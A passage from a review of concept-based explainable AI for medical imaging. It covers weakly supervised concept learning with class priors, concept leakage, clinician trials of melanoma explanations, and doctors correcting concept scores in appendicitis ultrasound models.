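Qwen2.5-VL's explanations received nearly perfect scores, yet the model classified none of the benign lesions as benign. The scores therefore measure whether a text applies BI-RADS sensibly to the concepts it mentions, which is a kind of plausibility. They give little evidence of whether those concepts are in the image and none of what the diagnosis depended on. Harmanani and colleagues observe that the ready-made models followed the guideline fluently but often contradicted the visual evidence.

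MedCBR's explanations should count as plausible but not faithful until they are tested further. One test would be to keep the concepts the same, reverse the diagnosis and ask the reasoning model for a new explanation. If its explanations for cancer and for a benign lesion were equally convincing, they would not be evidence for either diagnosis. Another test would be to withhold the diagnosis and have the model make its own from the concepts, which would make its text part of the decision.

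A disagreement between findings and diagnosis can also be a useful warning. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBUS, a system that uses both the image and radiologists' BI-RADS descriptors. It predicts a BI-RADS category and a separate probability of cancer, and flags lesions where the two conflict. After the team excluded the conflicting cases, none of the remaining lesions that IBUS had put in category 2 were cancers. They have not shown that the flags reduce errors in practice, but a radiologist would at least know which cases to look at again.

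### What the labels cost

MedCBR, IBUS and Bunnell's CBM all depend on concept labels from radiologists. Labelling fifteen concepts on 1,875 images requires about 28,000 yes-or-no judgements. For Bunnell's study, one radiologist annotated 10,291 images. Zhong and colleagues, whose collection covers 9,941 patients, say this work is time-consuming and could make larger datasets harder to build.

The labels are also inconsistent. The two radiologists in the study by Elverici and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.33 for margin type, one of the most important features in deciding whether to do a biopsy. When each repeated the task two months later, their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.71 and 0.83. A model trained on one radiologist's labels will learn that radiologist's habits as well as the feature.

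Radiologists agree more on simpler distinctions. In Bunnell's study, two radiologists reached a kappa of 0.73 when they chose only between a suspicious and an unsuspicious margin. MedCBR's five margin concepts require a finer distinction.

### Class averages in place of individual labels

A radiologist who cannot label thousands of images may still know roughly how often a feature occurs in each disease. A developer can use these frequencies, called class-level priors, together with the diagnosis of each training image, to train the concept predictor without labelling the concepts image by image.

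Suppose 80 per cent of malignant lesions have irregular margins. During training, the model scores a batch of ten malignant lesions for this concept. If m is the average score and π is the prior, here 0.8, the penalty is

L = −[π ln m + (1 − π) ln(1 − m)].

The penalty is 0.693 when the average score is 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.500 when the average reaches 0.8, so training pushes the scores up. But the formula contains only the average. Here are three sets of scores for a batch of eight lesions with irregular margins and two with smooth ones. A score above 0.5 counts as "irregular".

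| Scores | Average | Penalty | Lesions scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the eight irregular lesions, 0 for the two smooth ones | 0.8 | 0.500 | 10 |
| 0.8 for all ten | 0.8 | 0.500 | 8 |
| 0 for two of the irregular lesions, 1 for the other eight lesions | 0.8 | 0.500 | 6 |

The penalty can even be lower for the uninformative answer in the second row than for correct scores. If only seven lesions in the next batch have irregular margins, correct scores average 0.7 and incur a penalty of 0.526, while giving every lesion 0.8 still incurs a penalty of 0.500.

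A model can therefore satisfy the prior by recognising cancer and ignoring the margin. This is leakage, and the usual measure of concept accuracy may not reveal it. Suppose half the lesions are malignant, and 80 per cent of the malignant lesions and 20 per cent of the benign ones have irregular margins. A model that gives "irregular margin" a probability of 0.8 for every malignant lesion and 0.2 for every benign one has an AUC of 0.80 for that concept, although it cannot tell an irregular cancer from a smooth one. Calculating the AUC separately for malignant and benign lesions would expose the problem, because both values would be 0.5.

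In a related problem, learning from label proportions, the exact share of positives is known for each of many groups. *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that matching these shares yields an accurate predictor if the groups are random and one of the candidate predictors is perfect. If none is perfect, the candidate that best matches the shares can still predict individual cases poorly. Class-level priors supply even less information because they repeat the same averages for every batch.

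Exact counts would allow a stricter check. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also matches combinations of cases. If eight of ten lesions are irregular, both lesions are irregular in 56 of the 90 ordered pairs, or 0.622. Assigning every lesion a probability of 0.8 gives 0.64, so this check would reject the second row of the table but not the third, which also gives 0.622.

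### The Prior-guided Concept Predictor

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) introduced the Prior-guided Concept Predictor (PCP), which uses no concept labels on individual images. Its training pulls the average concept scores for each diagnosis towards that diagnosis's priors. It also rewards concept scores that resemble the typical profile of the correct diagnosis, which further encourages the model to encode the diagnosis in those scores.

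The researchers could check the concepts on two collections with expert labels: 10,198 images of white blood cells and the 200 skin images of PH². The table gives F1 scores in per cent. V-IP, an alternative to a CBM, queries one concept at a time, choosing the most informative one next.

| | White blood cells | PH² |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, trained on full labels | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Concepts, PCP | 79.0 | 69.0 |
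| Concepts, best image-text model without training | 41.4 | 43.8 |
| Diagnosis, black box | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Diagnosis, standard CBM | 96.1 | 77.1 |
| Diagnosis, CBM with PCP | 95.2 | 45.2 |
| Diagnosis, V-IP with full labels | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Diagnosis, V-IP with PCP | 96.2 | 87.5 |

PCP recovers much of the benefit of full labels. White blood cells probably suit it because cells of one type look alike, so many priors should be close to 0 or 100 per cent. If every cell of a type has a feature, the average for that type is also correct for each cell.

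On PH², the CBM with PCP failed. The researchers blame the small dataset and noisy priors for important signs of melanoma, such as an atypical pigment network. PCP's average score matched the prior of 0.97 for this sign among melanomas, but its F1 for the sign was only 61 per cent. If nearly all melanomas have the sign, most of the mistakes must be among the moles. V-IP did better because it can avoid concepts that the model scores badly.

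PCP was also tested with priors written by a language model. With these priors, the CBM's F1 on HAM10000 was 77.7 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent for the black box. On chest X-rays, the scores were 82.7 and 88.2 per cent respectively. Neither dataset has concept labels, so these results do not show whether the concept scores were right.

### A few labels and a better starting point

The hybrid CBM in Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, combines the two kinds of supervision. Patients with concept labels train the concept predictor in the usual way, and the penalty on averages applies to the rest. The priors also set the starting weights of the linear label predictor. For concept k, the weight starts at

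w = logit P(malignant | concept present) − logit P(malignant | concept absent),

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. In the example with 80 and 20 per cent, the probability of cancer is 0.8 with an irregular margin and 0.2 without one, so the starting weight is 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77.

The tests covered masses and calcifications on mammograms from CBIS-DDSM, and lung nodules on CT scans from LIDC-IDRI. With concept labels for 10 per cent of patients, the hybrid had an average concept AUC of 0.787 on calcifications, compared with 0.650 for a standard CBM. The corresponding scores were 0.741 and 0.619 on masses, and 0.642 and 0.597 on nodules. Image-text models without task-specific training scored around 0.50. The next table shows results averaged across tests with 0, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of patients labelled, and the effect of removing parts of the method.

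| Version | Masses: concepts | Masses: diagnosis | Calcifications: concepts | Calcifications: diagnosis | Nodules: concepts | Nodules: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.585 | 0.819 | 0.615 | 0.763 | 0.547 | 0.672 |
| Hybrid CBM | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.629 | 0.773 |
| Hybrid, no penalty on averages | 0.719 | 0.823 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.619 | 0.768 |
| Hybrid, random starting weights | 0.653 | 0.824 | 0.671 | 0.762 | 0.603 | 0.727 |

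The starting weights mattered most. Removing the penalty on averages changed the concept AUC by at most 0.01, while random starting weights lowered it by 0.03 to 0.09. Ma and Gilhuijs suggest that sensible starting weights stabilise the link between concepts and diagnosis. Without any concept labels, weights that started from the priors changed by less than half a per cent during training.

The same result has a less encouraging explanation. If "irregular margin" has a fixed positive weight, the easiest way to reduce the diagnosis error is to raise its score for any lesion that looks malignant. Because cancers often have irregular margins, the score then correlates with them, and its AUC rises even if the model has learned nothing about margins. With random weights, many concepts would start with the wrong sign. The mammogram results fit this explanation, since concept AUC rose by more than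 0.13 while diagnostic performance hardly changed. The paper does not report concept AUC separately for malignant and benign lesions, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

The saving in labels is also smaller than "10 per cent" suggests. The researchers calculated the priors from the training patients' concept labels, including those of patients they then treated as unlabelled. Priors based on general radiological knowledge are a fairer test. With these, the average concept AUC was 0.681 for masses, 0.726 for calcifications and 0.626 for nodules, still well above the standard CBM's.

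Replacing wrong concept scores with the stored labels raised the diagnosis AUC by 0.139 for nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. The nodule result needs care because "malignant" there means that radiologists rated the nodule as highly suspicious, not that a biopsy found cancer. Radiologists also supplied most of the concept labels, so the corrections partly reveal the malignancy label.

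### Outlining the lesion

Priors describe how often a feature occurs but not where it is. Outlining the lesion takes one drawing per image and can stop a model from using evidence from elsewhere in the image. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses outlines with 16 BI-RADS concepts on BrEaST, a small ultrasound collection. Training penalises the model when its margin or shape score draws on pixels outside the lesion, or when its shadowing score draws on pixels outside a band just below the lesion.

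A standard CBM had nearly the same diagnostic AUC as the black-box model (0.869 against 0.874), but only 15 per cent of the activation behind its margin, shape and echo scores lay inside the lesion. Training with lesion outlines raised this share to 82 per cent, the average concept AUC from 0.741 to 0.771 and the diagnostic AUC to 0.892. The increase in the share is unsurprising because training directly rewarded it, and the diagnostic gain is within the variation between test folds. Rough outlines kept the activation inside the lesion about as well as careful ones.

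Lesion outlines would help against artefacts beside the lesion, such as text or measurement marks. The margin score could still reflect some other suspicious feature inside the lesion, so the model would still need some margin labels from a radiologist.

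## Trials in which clinicians use or correct concept explanations

A concept explanation is useful in a clinic if it helps a doctor decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. One radiologist rated the relevance of XpertXAI's explanations, but those ratings do not show how the explanations affected a doctor's decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions without AI, with an AI's diagnosis, and with both its diagnosis and its explanation. The AI's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate. Adding the explanation increased their confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

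### Features that dermatologists defined

The team took ten features of melanoma and eight of ordinary moles from the dermoscopy literature, revised the list after feedback from dermatologists, and had a panel of dermatologists approve it. The melanoma features include grey patterns, thick branched lines, and black dots or globules near the edge of the lesion. Fourteen dermatologists then marked which features they saw, and where, in 3,611 images of biopsied melanomas and moles from HAM10000. One labelled every image, and the others each labelled 200 to 300 lesions.

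A network learned from these labels to predict the features, and its training also encouraged it to use the regions that the dermatologists had outlined. A fixed rule then diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma features, and a mole otherwise. The system is therefore a CBM with a label predictor as simple as the seven-point checklist. Its balanced accuracy on the test lesions was 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the same kind of network trained directly on the diagnoses, so the bottleneck did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

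The labels may explain part of that result. The dermatologists knew each biopsy result when they chose the features, because Chanda's team did not want to lose images to misdiagnosis. Someone who knows a lesion is a melanoma will look for melanoma features. One of the mole features, "melanoma simulator", describes a mole that looks like a melanoma, so using it presupposes the biopsy result. A single annotator used it for most of the moles, and it became the system's most common explanation for a mole. Many of the clinicians in the trial disagreed with it.

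### What the advice added and what the explanation added

Each clinician diagnosed a set of 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeated image. They diagnosed the same set three times between July and December 2022, with at least two weeks between rounds. In the first round the clinicians worked alone. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third they also saw the names of the features it had detected, outlines of the relevant regions, and a note on whether the evidence for each feature was strong.

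| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Agreement when the AI was right (estimate) | | 80% | 82% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by 6.1 points, a statistically significant gain. Adding the explanation raised it by a further 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (P = 0.34). Even with both, clinicians were about eight points less accurate than the AI alone.

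Confidence and trust rose significantly between the second and third rounds. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12 per cent for confidence and 18 per cent for trust, but the average ratings in their results rose by only 3 to 4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 10, confidence went from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the average rating stays at 3, but the average percentage change is an increase of 25 per cent.

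Practice may also explain some of the increase in confidence, since everyone saw the explanations in the last round, after diagnosing the same lesions twice. A comparison group that received only the AI's diagnosis in both of the last two rounds would have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

### More trust, but no better judgement of when to trust

With explanations, clinicians' agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.9 points, although this increase was not statistically significant. If explanations had helped them judge the AI, they would have agreed with it less often when it was wrong and more often when it was right. Chanda's team do not report agreement with correct advice, so the last row of the table estimates it by assuming that the AI was wrong on 19 per cent of the images, as its test accuracy implies. By this estimate, agreement with correct advice rose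 by only about two points, and the gap between agreement with correct and wrong advice narrowed from about 17 points to 14. This change is too uncertain to show that explanations harmed the clinicians' judgement, but there is no sign that they improved it.

The clinicians' trust also barely changed when the explanation showed that the system had found no strong evidence for any feature, averaging 6.96 in those cases and 6.95 in the rest. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis (7.55 when they did, 4.80 when they didn't). When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if they had also picked the same features, with a correlation of 0.23. Agreement is a reasonable basis for judging a colleague, but an explanation can seem plausible to a clinician without being faithful to how the AI reached its diagnosis.

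Clinicians who knew dermoscopy well gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who said they rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. Perhaps people need to know the vocabulary before a list of features helps them. If so, concept explanations may help least the general practitioners and trainees who most need a second opinion.

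### A small gain in the eye-tracking study

The same group later found a significant gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 lesions each. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later they saw its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (P = 0.013), a gain of 2.8 points, or less than half a lesion per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

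The order of the rounds was again fixed, so practice could account for some of this. The team cite evidence that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but the dermatologists could still have been more used to the task and the AI the second time. The study also included only 48 different lesions. The statistical test accounts for variation between dermatologists, but not for the chance that these explanations happened to suit these lesions.

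The team had also changed the classifier. The original could learn only from images with feature labels, so they added a separate output for the diagnosis and trained it on images without those labels as well. The new version had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent on lesions from the same sources as its training data and 76.9 per cent on lesions from a clinic left out of training, where a black box had about the same accuracy (77.1). But the new version is no longer a CBM, because it predicts the diagnosis directly from the image, as MedCBR does, and the features it lists may have played no part in that prediction. If the explanations did help these dermatologists, it may have been by drawing their attention to a part of the lesion worth checking, which even an unfaithful explanation can do.

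The dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the AI, a sign of greater effort. With the AI's diagnosis alone, they averaged 14.2 pauses per image when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7, partly because there was more on the screen to look at. When the AI was wrong, the number of pauses did not differ significantly between the two rounds, so the explanations did not clearly lead the dermatologists to look more closely at the cases that needed it.

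### Heat maps in similar trials

Most research on explanations for doctors concerns heat maps. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counted 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer; 17 used image-based explanations and eight used text built on concepts that dermatologists know. In a wider review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 72.5 per cent of the studies used heat maps or similar methods. Doctors generally rated these methods well in questionnaires, but the more rigorous studies had less favourable results.

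One of those studies closely resembles the melanoma trial. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The heat map led some of them to change their minds, and 31 per cent of those changes were wrong. In both trials, the AI's prediction raised accuracy by five or six percentage points, and the explanation added less than one.

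A trial can overstate the benefit of explanations if it has no round in which clinicians see the model's prediction without an explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without help and then again with heat maps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. But a heat map that marks a tumour also reveals that the model has found one, so the gain combines the effects of advice, explanation and a second look at the same scan.

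Chanda and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that named concepts should be safer than heat maps, because a doctor who spots a genuine sign in a highlighted area will assume that the model used it. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, gives an example. A specialist said that the heat map of a patient with Noonan syndrome emphasised the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign, but the map had only marked the eye region.

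The software also offered a second kind of explanation, which showed how relevant each region of the face was. The participants rated the two kinds similarly and used their names interchangeably. This suggests that doctors may not treat a concept explanation differently from a heat map. The melanoma trials cannot test this, because their explanations always showed named features and outlined regions together.

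### Correcting the findings in children's ultrasound scans

The clinicians in the melanoma trials could accept or reject the AI's diagnosis, but they could not change a concept score and have the model recompute the diagnosis. *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) presents models that allow this. The dataset includes 1,709 ultrasound images from 579 children and teenagers admitted to a hospital in Regensburg with suspected appendicitis. The nine concepts are findings that a physician confirmed as detectable on ultrasound, such as free fluid in the abdomen, inflamed tissue around the appendix, and whether the appendix was visible.

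A child may have up to 15 images, and no single image shows every finding. The model therefore encodes each image separately, combines the results with a network that processes them in sequence, and predicts the nine concepts and the diagnosis. Another version adds unnamed features to capture what the concepts miss, with a training penalty to limit overlap between the two. The table gives the AUC for predicting the diagnosis, whether the surgeon operated, and whether the appendicitis was complicated, for example by a perforation.

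| Model | Diagnosis | Surgery | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, one image | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| CBM, one image | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Black box, all images | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CBM, all images | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| CBM with unnamed features, all images | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Marcinkevičs and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80 as their main result, but it comes from the model with unnamed features. Every strict CBM did worse than the matching black box, though the test set had only about 58 children, so an AUC of this size is uncertain by roughly 0.06.

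To simulate corrections, the team replaced randomly chosen concept scores with the findings in the hospital's records. As they replaced more scores, the AUC for the diagnosis rose to about 0.85. The model with unnamed features improved only slightly, as did Bunnell's breast ultrasound model with its extra unit. Corrections also improved predictions of surgery, and on that task the simple one-image CBM overtook the models that used all the images. Corrections made no visible difference to predictions of complications.

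A doctor using the system would probably gain less than this, partly because of how the children were diagnosed. Of the 383 children with appendicitis, 232 had their appendix removed and the disease confirmed by a laboratory. The team classed the other 151 as cases because their appendix measured at least 6 mm across and they scored high enough on a clinical checklist. An appendix can be measured only if the scan shows it, so the recorded value of "appendix visible" carries information about how the team assigned the label as well as about the child.

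The concept predictions were also weak, so a doctor would have a lot to correct. The best-performing model detected a visible appendix with an AUC of 0.85, but free fluid with 0.58 and a thickened bowel wall with 0.45, which is no better than guessing. If a doctor checks and replaces all nine findings, she has read the scan herself, and the model only combines her findings into a prediction.

### When the person correcting the model is wrong or unsure

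Simulated corrections, such as those in Koh's 2020 study, assume a clinician who is never wrong or unsure. Suppose a model misjudges the blue-whitish veil in 20 per cent of lesions and a dermatologist misjudges it in 15 per cent. Replacing every model score with the stored label would remove all the errors, whereas replacing it with the dermatologist's reading would lower the error rate only to 15 per cent, a quarter of the simulated benefit. Her corrections would make the scores worse for any sign that the model reads more accurately than she does.

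Two dermatologists may also make different corrections. In the first round of the melanoma trial, when clinicians chose features without help, Chanda and colleagues measured how much pairs of clinicians agreed about the same lesion, from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical lists). The average was 0.28 and the median was close to zero, so about half the pairs shared almost no features. Overlap between the system's features and the clinicians' was similar (0.27). With so little agreement, the stored labels are one of several defensible readings, and a simulation that treats them as the truth does not account for the disagreement.

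A dermatologist could limit the damage by giving definite scores only to the concepts she is sure about and probabilities to the rest. If she can't decide whether the bluish haze in the invented lesion is a veil or a reflection, she could set the veil score to 0.5. The probability of melanoma would then be 52 per cent, compared with 71 per cent using the model's score and 29 per cent with no veil. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well concept models handle uncertain answers like this.

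One of their tests used chest X-rays, with 13 findings as the concepts and "no finding" as the label. They made the simulated corrections less and less certain and measured how much the corrections still helped. Models trained only on definite labels lost much of the benefit, with significant drops even at low levels of uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of it, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. A developer who wants doctors to be able to answer "possibly" therefore has to plan for it before training.

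The developer also has to choose a probability to represent "possibly". The workers who labelled the bird photographs had marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. Collins's team tried several probabilities for "probably", and the choice sometimes greatly changed the accuracy after corrections. Corrections also worked much better when they used the average answer for a species instead of the answer for the individual photograph. Koh's team had used species-wide labels, so the earlier bird simulations were probably too optimistic.

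Collins and colleagues then recruited 89 people online to describe two birds each, giving a probability for every attribute they thought possible. About half the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. Most participants judged their own certainty reasonably well, but on average they gave likely attributes too high a probability and unlikely ones too low, and a few misjudged their certainty badly. When the team fed these answers to the models, some corrected a wrong identification, but others made a right one wrong. These errors occurred even though a program with access to the correct species chose which attributes to ask about, which is help a real user would not have.

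These participants were lay people looking at birds, and a radiologist should be better at recognising free fluid than they were at describing a beak. But expertise doesn't help with features that aren't visible in the image, such as a tail hidden behind a branch or the layers of an appendix hidden behind bowel gas. Collins and colleagues suspect that forcing people to give a definite answer in such cases is worse than recording their doubt. The public web tool that Marcinkevičs and colleagues built for their appendicitis model allows only 0 or 1 when a doctor corrects a finding.
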